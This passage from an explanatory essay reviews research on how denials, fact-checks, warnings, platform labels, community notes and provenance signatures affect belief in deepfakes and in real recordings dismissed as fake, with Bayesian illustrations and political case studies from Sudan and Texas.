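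The commenters apparently judged by politics and reputation first, so their distrust does not show that they were good at spotting fakes. Mohamed also studied a post with a fabricated recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, planning an attack on civilians. Of the top comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. Most commenters attacked the person who had posted the recording or the story around it, and some accepted it as real while defending what the general seemed to say.

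In a third Sudanese case, many people rejected real footage because of such loyalties. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the claim that Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that videos of him alive were fakes. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, in which only 52.6 per cent of 378 people who had seen such a video believed it was real. The doubt helped Hemedti's enemies, whereas a liar's dividend usually helps the person shown in real footage, who wants to disown it.

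### False labels and general warnings

Other people can also discredit a genuine recording by attaching a false correction to it. A community note on X labelled a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians as fake. According to Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026), six detection tools classified the original upload as real, and news outlets had covered the remarks. Clark and Lewandowsky found in the bribery experiment that a false warning on real footage reduced the footage's effect by about a third.

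Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested a false fact-check of a speech that contained nothing scandalous. They showed 788 Dutch participants a real video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, called for joint action on climate change. Some then read an invented fact-check claiming that the climate lobby had used AI to fake his words. Others read a milder one claiming that the speech contained inaccuracies, and a control group read neither.

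Both fact-checks made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. In a preliminary test with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check and 3.78 with the deepfake claim. Participants found the deepfake claim less believable than the milder one, yet it reduced the video's credibility just as much. A false claim may therefore make people less sure of what they have watched even if it doesn't convince them.

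However, support for the EU's climate policy did not change. True fact-checks of fakes also affect credibility without a matching change in opinion, and here that limits the harm a liar can do. Hameleers and Marquart did not ask what participants thought of Timmermans, and the accusation came from a supposed fact-checker, so the experiment shows little about what a politician gains by making the claim personally. The groups were also not perfectly matched, since two that had seen exactly the same material in the first round differed significantly in how credible they found the video. Small differences should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

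People can come to doubt real footage even when nobody has disputed it. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, placed a general warning above some videos, telling viewers that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In their first experiment, an actor playing a politician proposed requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some participants saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The researchers analysed only participants who knew Romney's party, since only they would find the clip surprising.

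| Video | Called it a deepfake, no warning | Called it a deepfake, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician | 24.2% | 35.4% |
| Real clip of Romney | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The warning raised suspicion of the fake and the real clip by almost the same amount, so it did not help participants tell them apart. In the case of the essential oils video, it raised suspicion of the real version by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale and of the deepfake by 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read the warning were also 14 points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

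A general warning raises the starting chance that any recording is fake, which helps both the victim of a deepfake and a politician caught on a genuine recording. By Bayes' rule, as in the table of denials above, if half of all guilty people deny, raising the starting chance from 20 to 50 per cent doubles the chance of a fake after a denial, from 33 to 67 per cent, whether or not the denial is true.

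Ternovski and colleagues chose clips in which a politician said something unexpected and put the warning directly above the video. Someone who hears about deepfakes on the news and watches an ordinary speech a week later will probably be less suspicious than their participants were. The result therefore counts more against alarming notices beside videos than against teaching people about deepfakes, and the researchers caution against applying it to every kind of information.

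### How to make a denial checkable

If anyone can check a denial, its credibility does not depend on how often other people lie. Two kinds of technology can help, each for different people.

Some AI companies put an invisible watermark in what their tools produce. When Lead Stories examined a clip of an officer freeing a bear cub in October 2026, OpenAI's Verify tool found a watermark called SynthID, which showed that the video came from OpenAI's tools (*FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026). A watermark like this can prove that a denial is true, but its absence proves very little, because a forger can choose a generator that adds none.

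Signed provenance data makes it harder for a politician to dismiss a signed recording as fake. Under the C2PA standard, which an industry coalition maintains, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of which device made a recording, when, and what edits followed. This helps an honest victim of a deepfake less directly, because the fake has no valid signature, but most real recordings don't have one either.

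How much the missing signature counts depends on how many genuine recordings carry one. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate this with Bayes' rule for an unsigned political recording that has also passed a deepfake detector:

chance that it is genuine = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of circulating recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings with a signature, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. The table uses their formula with π = 30 per cent, s = 90 per cent and f = 5 per cent. The last column adds a denial by the person shown, assuming that half of guilty people would deny.

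| Genuine recordings that carry a signature | Chance that the unsigned recording is fake | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 8% | 15% |
| 90% | 31% | 47% |

When no one signs recordings, a viewer should hardly believe the denial, because the detector has already removed most fakes. When nearly everyone signs, the same denial makes the recording almost 50 per cent likely to be fake. With a detector that catches only 70 per cent of fakes, the figures in the bottom row would be 58 and 73 per cent. Widespread signing helps victims of deepfakes, because a forger can't sign on behalf of a real camera, but it equally helps a guilty person filmed on an old phone that doesn't sign recordings.

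The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of political recordings is synthetic, and Darapaneni and colleagues concede that most viewers do not update their beliefs this way. They describe C2PA use as still low in 2026. Anyone can also strip the C2PA record from a file, and WhatsApp removes such data by default, so many genuine signed recordings will reach viewers without their signatures.

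Witnesses to war crimes are among the people least likely to have signed recordings. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, argues that the International Criminal Court can't reject footage that victims or journalists shot on ordinary devices just because it lacks a credential. A signature also can't prove that a scene was not staged. Detectors give probabilities, and they can wrongly flag authentic video compressed by an app or filmed in difficult conditions. A whistleblower who films a bribe may also remove the identifying data to stay anonymous.

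Chesney and Citron foresaw that people might also prove their denials by recording their own lives continuously, which would give them an alibi against any fake. They worried about the effect on privacy. The practice would also favour people who can afford it, and they would have to hand over their recordings whenever someone challenged them.

Dashti's own proposal is less expensive. The side presenting a recording would first have to give a basic account of where it came from. The court would then examine the recording more closely only if the objecting party gave a concrete reason to doubt it, because anyone can easily say "it could be AI," while forensic checks are slow and expensive. The accused would not have to prove that the recording is fake.

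When a politician says a video is a deepfake, reporters could ask for details they can check. An impersonated mayor can often point to the original clip that the forger altered, or show that he was in another city that day. A mayor who lies about a real video must either give details that reporters could disprove or refuse to give any, and refusing gives viewers a reason to doubt the denial.

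## Whether the impersonated person's denial works as well as a fact-check

No published experiment appears to have compared the impersonated person's own denial of a deepfake with a fact-check or label of the same deepfake. Dan tested a fact-check, and Clark, Lewandowsky and Spearing tested warnings. The team that faked speeches by Pelosi and Buma tested a fact-check and general advice, and Petrova mentions no reply from either politician. Schiff and colleagues tested politicians' own denials, but those denials were false and the recordings were real. The evidence on true denials is therefore indirect and comes from experiments, most of them older than deepfakes, on rumours, company scandals and invented news.

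### Knowledge and motive

The impersonated person knows things that a fact-checker can only infer. A mayor impersonated in a faked confession knows whether the conversation took place. A journalist has to look for an original clip, which may not exist if the forger generated the whole scene, or run a detector, which gives only a probability. The mayor can also respond on video within minutes, so viewers can compare the real face and voice with the copy.

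That comparison will help less as generators improve. Opponents can also call a video denial a fake, as supporters of Sudan's army did with videos showing Hemedti alive. In the experiments on false denials, the American and German participants read the politician's reply as text, so the experiments did not measure what the speaker's face and voice add.

The mayor has a motive to deny even a genuine recording, whereas a fact-checker usually has no stake in the answer. Bayes' rule, applied to invented figures, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If every innocent mayor and half of the guilty ones deny, a denial doubles the odds that the recording is fake. If a fact-checker calls 80 per cent of fakes fake, and wrongly calls 2 per cent of genuine recordings fake, that verdict is 40 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording, so it multiplies the odds by 40.

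| What the viewer has heard | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the recording is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 20% |
| The denial | 2 | 33% |
| The fact-check | 40 | 91% |
| Both | 80 | 95% |

The last row assumes that the fact-checker reached the verdict independently. If the article only repeats the mayor's denial, readers' estimate should stay at 33 per cent.

The fact-check's advantage also depends on trust. If a viewer thinks the fact-checker would clear this mayor half the time even if the recording were genuine, the verdict multiplies the odds of a fake by only 1.6. The chance of a fake then rises to 29 per cent, slightly less than after the mayor's own denial. If another viewer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the mayor would deny a genuine recording, the denial alone raises the chance of a fake from 20 to 71 per cent. A denial could therefore work better than a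 fact-check with the mayor's supporters and worse with everyone else.

### Denials by the target of a rumour

Psychologists studied how people respond to denials of rumours long before deepfakes. In *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz varied who issued the denial. The sources differed in how honest they seemed and in how "appropriate" they seemed, meaning how much knowledge and status they had. Denials reduced people's belief in the rumour and their anxiety about it more when they saw the source as honest. Appropriateness made no reliable difference on average, but the researchers also report an additive effect of the two qualities, so knowledge may still help a source whom people consider honest.

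This may weaken the impersonated person's main advantage over a fact-checker, which is first-hand knowledge. If audiences look first at honesty, that knowledge does little to help a mayor whom voters already distrust. The experiment was about an organisation's closure, though, and a person accused of a crime has a stronger motive to lie than someone denying that an office will close.

Associate Professor Lim of the University of New South Wales made a similar judgement about Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, who responded to a deepfake that targeted her by posting it on X and calling it out. In BusinessThink's *What are the best weapons in the battle against deepfakes?*, Lim called this a brilliant approach for someone with an excellent reputation or track record, but thought that someone with a "sordid reputation" would only draw more attention to the fake. This is an expert's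 opinion that nobody tested on Meloni's audience, but it fits the finding about honesty.

Denials seem to work to some extent. In three laboratory simulations reported in *Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, by Bordia, Difonzo and colleagues, denials generally reduced belief in a false rumour and the anxiety it caused. The source may also affect how widely people share a denial. In *Debunking rumors on social media*, Pal, Chua and Goh surveyed 276 people to find beliefs that might lead them to share a denial, and one was that a credible source encourages sharing. Their answers may not match what they actually share.

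An impersonated person who replies must also decide whether to accuse someone. Vafeiadis, Bortree and colleagues (2019), in *Refuting fake news on social media*, studied nonprofit organisations facing false rumours about how they handled people's private data. Participants saw the organisation either deny the rumour or attack its source. On average, attacking the source reduced the rumour's credibility more than denying it did. Among participants who cared little about the issue, however, the attack made the rumour more credible.

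That exception could matter a great deal for deepfakes, because many people who scroll past a video of a politician have little interest in the politician or the subject. An attack may persuade the interested minority but suggest to everyone else that there is a real dispute. The experiment had no group that saw an outsider's fact-check, so it shows only how to word a target's reply. The reply also attacked the source of the fake news, whereas the attack in Spearing's crash experiment discredited the woman who seemed to be speaking in the video.

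### When the verdict comes later

A denial can look more successful than it is if researchers measure its effect before the facts are established. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, make this criticism of earlier research on companies. They ran two experiments on a case of management misconduct in which participants later learned whether the organisation was responsible.

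In the pilot study, an organisation that denied responsibility and was then found responsible suffered more damage to its reputation and made people angrier. The main study confirmed this and compared silence, denial and a constructive response called positive action. Once participants learned that the organisation was guilty, its reputation was significantly better after positive action than after denial or silence.

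If a false denial does a guilty person more damage once it is exposed, fewer guilty people should risk one. A denial then becomes better evidence of innocence, which indirectly helps honest victims. But the damage occurs only if somebody investigates and the audience hears the result. The American and German experiments on false denials ended before that stage, and a politician may expect voters to have lost interest before any result comes out.

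Coombs and colleagues' main results concern guilty organisations, so they don't show how much an innocent one gains when an investigation later clears it. For example, a mayor might deny a deepfake on Monday and a fact-checker might confirm on Thursday that it was fake. The fact-check might repair whatever damage the denial did not, or it might reach people who had already made up their minds. An impersonated person could also use the constructive approach by asking an outside laboratory to examine the recording and promising in advance to publish the result, a promise that a guilty person would have good reason not to make.

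### Denying and explaining

What a correction says may matter more than who issues it. In *Displacing misinformation about events* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler tested two corrections to a report about a fictitious politician who resigned amid suggestions that prosecutors were investigating him. One was a denial backed by a letter from the prosecutors. The other said he had resigned to run a university. This alternative explanation was significantly more effective than the denial, even though a letter from prosecutors is much better evidence than politicians can usually offer.

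The result fits one explanation of the continued influence effect, that people keep relying on a false cause because nothing has replaced it. It also makes denials harder to compare with fact-checks, because a fact-check usually gives reasons and often says where the footage came from, whereas a denial may be a single sentence. If a fact-check worked better in an experiment, this might be because of its explanation rather than the fact-checker's independence. A mayor who gave the same explanation might then do equally well.

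With a deepfake, often all that needs explaining is why the recording exists. "I never said that" leaves viewers wondering what they watched, while "somebody put new words into my speech at the school opening" tells them. Saying only "it's a deepfake" falls in between, because it names a cause but is so general that anyone can say it about anything. This generality may be why Schiff and colleagues found that a claim of misinformation hardly outperformed a simple denial.

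Explaining the recording is not always enough. Whittaker, the politician accused in the crash experiment, might prove that he was elsewhere, but he could not say who was driving, and neither could a fact-checker unless the police had found the driver. Neither could therefore fully repair his reputation this way.

The case for explanations should also not rely too heavily on Nyhan and Reifler's experiment. FORRT's *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2026 replication with new data and a 2021 reanalysis of the original data, but gives no outcome for either.

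### Corrections from people who gain nothing by them

If self-interest weakens a denial, a correction from someone who benefits from the falsehood should be especially persuasive. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested refutations of rumours about the 2010 US health care law. Statements from unlikely sources could make people more willing to reject a rumour whatever their politics, but only in certain circumstances. Berinsky also warns that repeating a rumour to refute it can strengthen it, though later experiments on written corrections suggest the risk is smaller than it seemed.

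The impersonated person is the most likely source of a denial. By Berinsky's logic, the best person to refute a deepfake of a Democratic candidate would be a prominent Republican, and the candidate's own party would be among the worst sources. But a rival has good reason not to help an opponent two weeks before an election, so such a refutation is often unavailable when a candidate needs it most.

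A fact-check may not work much better just because its source is independent. In a British experiment on a claim about immigration and the health service, the same fact-check had about the same effect whether it was attributed to an independent organisation, a left-wing newspaper or a right-wing one. None of these sources was the target of the claim, so the experiment does not show how well the fact-check would have worked if attributed to the target.

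In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, Lu tested deepfakes in which an influential person who had spread a false claim appeared to retract it. The 1,346 participants saw a serious, purely humorous or satirical version, or were in a control group. All three versions reduced belief in the false claim, but support for the related policy did not differ between the groups. Among supporters of the person shown, the purely humorous version corrected beliefs better than the satirical one. Lu attributes this difference partly to how much viewers mentally argued against the video.

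Lu calls this technique "deepfake self-debunking", which could easily be confused with a victim's denial. In Lu's experiment, the person shown had made the false claim and never retracted it, so the retraction is fabricated. When a mayor denies a deepfaked confession, the denial is real and the confession is fabricated. The motives also differ, since retracting one's own claim is embarrassing while denying a scandal is convenient. Viewers should therefore find a retraction more credible than a denial, for the same reason that an unlikely source is credible.

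Lu's result is therefore weak evidence about denials. It does suggest that a correction can work when it comes in the face and voice of the person at the centre of the story. But Lu had no group that heard the same correction from someone else, so the result can't isolate the effect of the face and voice. Fabricating a retraction also has serious drawbacks as a practical remedy. Campaigners who do it show a real person saying something they never said, and that person can then truthfully say that opponents make deepfakes of them.

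### Zyon Lewis's denial inside a fact-check

The video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico shows what a denial and a fact-checker's own evidence can each add to an article. On 20 October 2026 an account on X using Zyon Lewis's name posted the video with a false accusation that Talarico had sexually assaulted Lewis at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. Talarico did teach at the school between 2011 and 2013, so the lie included a true detail that anyone could look up.

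A reporter called the real Lewis the next day, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Lewis disowned the video and called it "very bad AI". When the reporter asked whether Talarico had ever abused him, Lewis replied, "No, not at all," and said Talarico was a great teacher. He suspected that someone had made the video using pictures and posts from his Facebook account.

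The fact-checker's own evidence was only about the video. A detection tool rated the two clips in the post 99.1 and 99.8 per cent likely to be AI-generated. The article also cited lip movements that did not match the sound, a strangely still body and a monotone voice, and a search of news sites found no established outlet reporting the accusation. All of this could have been true even if an assault had taken place in 2012. Lewis's answer to the second question was the only direct evidence of whether one had.

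Lewis was also an unusually good witness. The video accused Talarico, so Lewis had no crime of his own to deny and was clearing the person he had supposedly accused. In a faked confession, the impersonated person is also the accused, so the denial loses this advantage. The fact-check, in turn, established that the denial came from Lewis, which he could not easily have done himself. The reporter had spoken to him, whereas a viewer who found a post from an unknown man saying "that isn't me" would have had to decide which of two accounts in the same name was his.

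Lead Stories published its fact-check the day after the post, without waiting for Talarico's campaign to answer its request for comment. A target who responds to fact-checkers can apparently speed up a fact-check as well as strengthen it. It is unknown how many people who saw the video also saw the article, or what they then thought of Talarico.

### How Talarico's campaign answered AI advertisements

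For most of 2026 the same candidate faced a different kind of fake, against which a flat denial would have been little use. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republicans in Senate races, published an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico read posts that the real Talarico had written on X. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported that the advertisement also appeared to include some invented commentary. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the rest as "Talarico's real words" and had no comment on the additions.

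Talarico could not say "I never said that" about the posts. His spokesperson, JT Ennis, instead told KEYT that the Republican candidates were "scared of James Talarico" and were making deepfakes to mislead Texans. The campaign responded the same way in its statement in the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad*. This is the attack response that Vafeiadis and colleagues tested, and it did not tell viewers which remarks were invented.

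In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, released six more AI advertisements, including one in which Talarico seemed to wear a dress and sing about changing the gender of "all your offspring". Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the advertisements had received roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Ennis again accused opponents of "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI", but the detailed correction came from Tuquero, who reported that Talarico had said on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another advertisement used his remark about a "giant welcome mat" at the border but left out the second half, which called for "a lock on the door".

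Few viewers can have believed Talarico really sang that song, so proving the footage fake would have corrected very little. The harmful claim was about his policies, and by October Talarico was answering it in person. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a campaign advertisement in which he walks among television sets playing the Republican advertisements and says, "No, I don't support sex change surgeries for kids." He adds that he does not need AI because the truth about his opponent, Ken Paxton, "is bad enough". Another of his advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI".

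This reply used the candidate's real face and voice to make a specific denial and attack the people behind the fakes. It also replayed the accusations to anyone who had missed them, though this was a smaller risk after months of advertising than it would have been at the start. Talarico could pay to show voters his denial, which Lewis and most private people can't do. Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that candidates who answer false stories have less time for their own message. None of these reports measured whether the campaign's replies changed what voters thought of Talarico.

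### The missing experiment

An experiment to compare the remedies directly needs at least six groups, with participants assigned to them at random.

| What the group sees | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No fake | Gives the baseline opinion of the person |
| The fake alone | Shows how much harm there is to undo |
| The fake and the person's denial | Gives the share undone by the denial |
| The fake and a fact-check | Gives the share undone by the fact-check |
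| The fake, the denial and the fact-check | Shows whether either adds to the other |
| The fake and a platform label | Shows whether a short notice does as well |

The groups have to be large. For a comparison of two averages, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power), the number needed is

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

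Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the gain from false denials of text reports, requires about 390 people per group, or about 2,350 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 per group, or 9,420 in all.

The smaller difference is the more realistic target. Suppose the fake lowers opinion by half a standard deviation, the fact-check undoes 80 per cent of that, and the denial undoes 60 per cent. The two remedies differ by 0.1 standard deviations. If the fake does only half as much harm, the difference shrinks to 0.05, and each group needs about 6,280 people to detect it. Researchers comparing corrections therefore need a fake that lowers opinion substantially, and should test it on a small sample first.

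Showing that a denial works *as well as* a fact-check is harder still, because a real difference can go undetected when the groups are too small. Researchers would have to state in advance the largest gap they would count as equal. If they chose 0.1 standard deviations, the standard equivalence test would need about 1,710 people per group, even if the two remedies truly had the same effect.

Nyhan and Reifler's result suggests that if only the fact-check explained how the forger made the video, that explanation might determine which text worked better. The researchers could write one explanation and put it under the mayor's name for some participants and under a journalist's for others. A version with no explanation would show how much the explanation adds. The researchers should also measure belief in the recording, belief in the bribe and opinion of the mayor separately.

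Using an invented mayor would avoid harming a real one, but an invented mayor has no reputation for honesty, which Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz found makes a denial persuasive. The experimenters could first give participants a short profile that presents the mayor as trustworthy to half of them and untrustworthy to the rest, much as Spearing and colleagues did with their witness.

The experiment would be far more informative with two more groups that see a genuine recording of a confession, one with a false denial and one without. If the denial helped a guilty mayor as much as an innocent one, its success in the main experiment would be no reason to recommend that viewers trust denials. With the added groups, the experiment would have eight groups of 1,570, or 12,560 people, fewer than the 15,287 whom Schiff and colleagues surveyed for their five experiments on false denials.

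## How platform labels and community notes compare

Researchers have compared platform labels with one another more directly than they have compared denials with fact-checks. Two teams randomly assigned different labels to the same AI-generated pictures and asked a total of 8,597 people what they believed. Both teams used still images in mock social media posts, and neither asked what participants thought of anyone pictured. The results are therefore better evidence on whether a label stops people believing a fake than on whether it repairs a reputation.

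### Labels about origin and labels about truth

The label "AI-generated" describes only how a picture was made, while "false" means that its claim is untrue. A reader who sees the first label can therefore reasonably go on believing the claim, as with the AI video of JD Vance. Viewers of the mayor's faked confession would make the same mistake if they thought the video used AI to dramatise a real bribe.

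If a deepfake shows someone taking a bribe, a platform's "AI-generated" label makes the same point as the person's denial, "that's a deepfake", but the platform isn't trying to escape a scandal. Neither statement addresses whether the person has taken a bribe.

In practice, people often take an AI label to mean that the content is false. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which readers rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story. This assumption helps victims of deepfakes but hurts people who use AI to present something true. It may also weaken over time, because much AI-generated content is harmless entertainment, and people who often see the label on jokes may stop treating it as a warning.

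### American tests of the wording

In October 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 3,223 Americans a post containing one of 14 images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. The subjects included politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, so some images came close to impersonation. One group saw the post alone, and the other four saw it with a small banner underneath. In December the team ran a second experiment with 4,356 other people and 29 images. This time some banners described how the image was made, some warned that it "could mislead people", and some did both.

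Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claim. The table shows how much lower belief was, in standard deviations, than among people who saw no label.

| Experiment | What the banner stated | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| October | Made with AI | 0.14 |
| October | Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 0.27 |
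| October | False, reviewed by fact-checkers | 0.23 |
| December | Altered, and could mislead | 0.28 |
| December | Made with AI, and could mislead | 0.34 |

Every label in both experiments lowered belief, but none by much. The average participant who read "AI-generated" in October was more sceptical than roughly 56 per cent of those who saw no label (50 per cent would mean the label had no effect). For the strongest banner in December, the figure was about 63 per cent.

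The October results are only weak evidence that "AI-generated" works less well than a verdict. Only "Manipulated" did significantly better, and the advantage of "False" was small enough to be due to chance. In December, a warning that the image could mislead people added less to the banner's effect on credibility when the banner already said that AI had made the image. Participants had apparently already concluded that it could mislead. They rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "misleading" for judging whether the content was true.

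The plain "AI-generated" label had only small effects on how likely people said they were to share, like or comment on the post, none of them distinguishable from zero in either experiment. In the October experiment, the other three labels reduced people's stated willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share things because they find them funny or relevant, so they may pass on a picture they know is fake.

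This is bad for an impersonated person because each share can bring the fake to new viewers, some of whom will see a copy without the label. But these results measure stated intentions, which predict behaviour imperfectly, so they aren't directly comparable with the fall in actual reposts after early community notes on X.

The experiments probably overstate how well labels work, because each participant saw a single post with nothing else competing for attention. Even so, some participants admitted that they had missed the banner at first glance, as Spearing and colleagues expected people to do with ordinary labels. Wittenberg and colleagues did not include a group that never saw the post, so nobody can calculate what share of the images' effect the labels undid.

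### A Dutch test of who signs the correction

In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) studied whether it matters who a correction comes from. In April 2025, 1,018 people representative of the Dutch population each saw one post containing an image made with Grok, the AI tool built into X. Five of the ten images exaggerated the effects of climate change, for example by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five misrepresented immigration, for example by showing refugees pitching tents in a public park. The images showed invented events, and none attributed false statements to a real person.

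The researchers tested 30 images beforehand and dropped those that people found either obviously fake or highly convincing. This left room for belief to move in both directions, but the experiment did not cover highly convincing fakes, which most need a correction.

One group saw no label. The others saw a tag that attributed the correction to AI ("Made with AI"), to independent fact-checkers, or to other users ("Readers added context"). The message under each tag differed only in the source it named. It said the source had determined that AI created the photo, and that "The claim in this post is misleading."

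The "AI label" in this experiment also included a verdict, unlike the plain label in the American study, and the "community note" included no reasons, unlike most real notes. The experiment attributed the same message to three different sources. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the source, but it can't show much about whether real notes outperform real labels.

Participants rated the image's credibility and their belief that the event had happened, both from 1 to 7.

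| What accompanied the image | Credibility | Belief in the event | Better than no label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.72 | 3.07 | |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 | Not overall; for belief about immigration, only in an unplanned analysis |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 | Not overall; for credibility of climate images, only in an unplanned analysis |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 | Not in the planned overall test; yes for belief about immigration |

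In the planned test on all ten images, no intervention did significantly better than no label. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels had limited impact overall and that AI-generated pictures are harder to correct than text.

Their planned test was demanding because it compared all four averages at once. The differences narrowly missed significance for credibility (p = 0.069) and missed it more clearly for belief (p = 0.14). A more direct test of whether labels help combines the three labelled groups and compares them with the unlabelled one. Assuming four groups of equal size, which reproduces the published test statistics, the labels together lowered credibility by 0.29 points and belief by 0.31. Differences that large would arise by chance about two or three times in a hundred.

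This calculation is less trustworthy than a preregistered test, but it changes how the two studies compare. The Dutch labels lowered belief by about 0.16 standard deviations. The American labels, combined in the same way, lowered it by 0.21 in October and 0.25 in December. The Dutch estimates are only somewhat smaller, although the studies' conclusions look opposed ("every label works" against "no easy fix"). The Dutch sample was also about a quarter of the size of the second American one. With about 250 people in each group, the Dutch experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups but would usually miss one of 0.15.

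Belief was also low among people who saw no label, averaging 3.07 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Most already doubted that the event had happened, so there was little false belief for a label to correct.

### Why notes did best on immigration

Among the 516 people who saw an immigration image, belief in the event averaged 3.31 with no label and 2.56 with the community note, a significant difference of about 0.37 standard deviations (p = 0.02). Among the 502 who saw a climate image, the planned tests showed no benefit from any label.

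The note worked better than no label, but not significantly better than the AI label or the fact-check label, even on immigration. The evidence that notes help with such images is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are the best remedy.

The note lowered the image's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views and among those with little trust in fact-checkers. Weikmann and colleagues offer two explanations. People who already oppose immigration believe the false picture more to begin with, which leaves more to correct, and a note from other readers may provoke less resistance than a verdict from an institution. If the second explanation is right, notes might reach people whom fact-checkers can't persuade. However, the team tested many combinations of label, topic and attitude, and a few would probably look significant by chance. An earlier American study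 of false posts about COVID-19, which they cite, found notes particularly ineffective for people on the political right.

If notes do persuade people who distrust institutions, they could help a politician impersonated in a deepfake that appeals to such voters. Those voters would distrust the politician's own denial as much as a fact-check, and probably more. But the immigration images made a claim about refugees in general. Judging a claim about a named politician involves party loyalty and existing opinions of that person, and neither team's experiment measured how those change a note's effect.

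### Which corrections people think work

*Journalistic interventions matter* (Jia and Lee, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey in which 1,003 American adults saw an example of a label, then rated how effective they thought labels from different sources were and how confident they felt in them. On a scale from 1 to 7, professional fact-checkers averaged 4.24, news organisations 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. The difference between fact-checkers and news organisations was not statistically significant, but fact-checkers rated significantly higher than algorithms and users. Republicans rated every source lower than Democrats did.

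Users got the lowest ratings in this survey, yet the message signed by readers did at least as well as the others in the Dutch experiment. Both results can be right, because the survey measured opinions about labellers and no participant had a false belief to correct. People with more trust in the news media gave higher ratings to every kind of label, including those from algorithms and other users. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general attitude towards corrections as well as a judgement about each source.

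Weikmann and colleagues cite research showing that fact-checkers' warnings work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. In their own data, participants who trusted fact-checkers more did not respond more strongly to the fact-check label.

Some people may never notice a label's source. Dutch participants who had seen a label were more likely to name its source correctly afterwards, but seeing it explained only 5 per cent of the variation in answers for the note, against 24 per cent for the fact-check label. If the note's source was the least memorable and the note still did best, its success may have had little to do with people's opinion of other users.

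In early 2022 few Americans had seen a community note, so respondents may have taken "labels by other users" to mean a stranger's comments rather than text approved by people with differing views. Jia and Lee cite an experiment in which a correction from an expert reduced misperceptions but one from a fellow user did not. Notes might score higher in a survey today, or lower among people who have seen bad ones.

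Perceived effectiveness still matters in practice, because a platform will struggle to keep labels its users despise. But it is a poor guide to how much of a deepfake's effect a label will remove.

### What happens to the fakes without a label

Users who grow used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabeled video is genuine, even though many fakes never receive a label or a note. Wittenberg and colleagues call this "implied authenticity". Their study could not test for it because each participant saw only one post.

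The cited evidence comes from written headlines and is mixed. In one line of research, warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Research on headlines labelled as AI-generated gives less support for this effect. None of the deepfake experiments described so far tested whether labels on some videos make people believe unlabelled ones.

Viewers would be reasonable to think this way. Suppose 30 per cent of the surprising political clips in someone's feed are fakes, and the platform labels some of the fakes but never a genuine clip. The more fakes it labels, the more likely an unlabelled clip is to be real. The table shows this probability, calculated with Bayes' rule. Its last column adds a denial by the person shown, assuming as before that half of guilty people would deny.

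| Share of fakes that the platform labels | Chance that an unlabelled clip is fake | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 46% |
| 60% | 15% | 26% |
| 90% | 4% | 8% |

Good labelling helps most victims, because most of their fakes carry a label. But it hurts victims whose fakes the platform missed, because a missing label becomes evidence that a video is real. When a mayor denies a video on a platform with no labelling, a viewer should think it almost as likely as not that the video is fake. If the platform labels 90 per cent of fakes and this video has no label, the viewer should hardly believe the mayor. Victims whose fakes the platform missed have more to gain from getting it to add the label than from repeating the denial.

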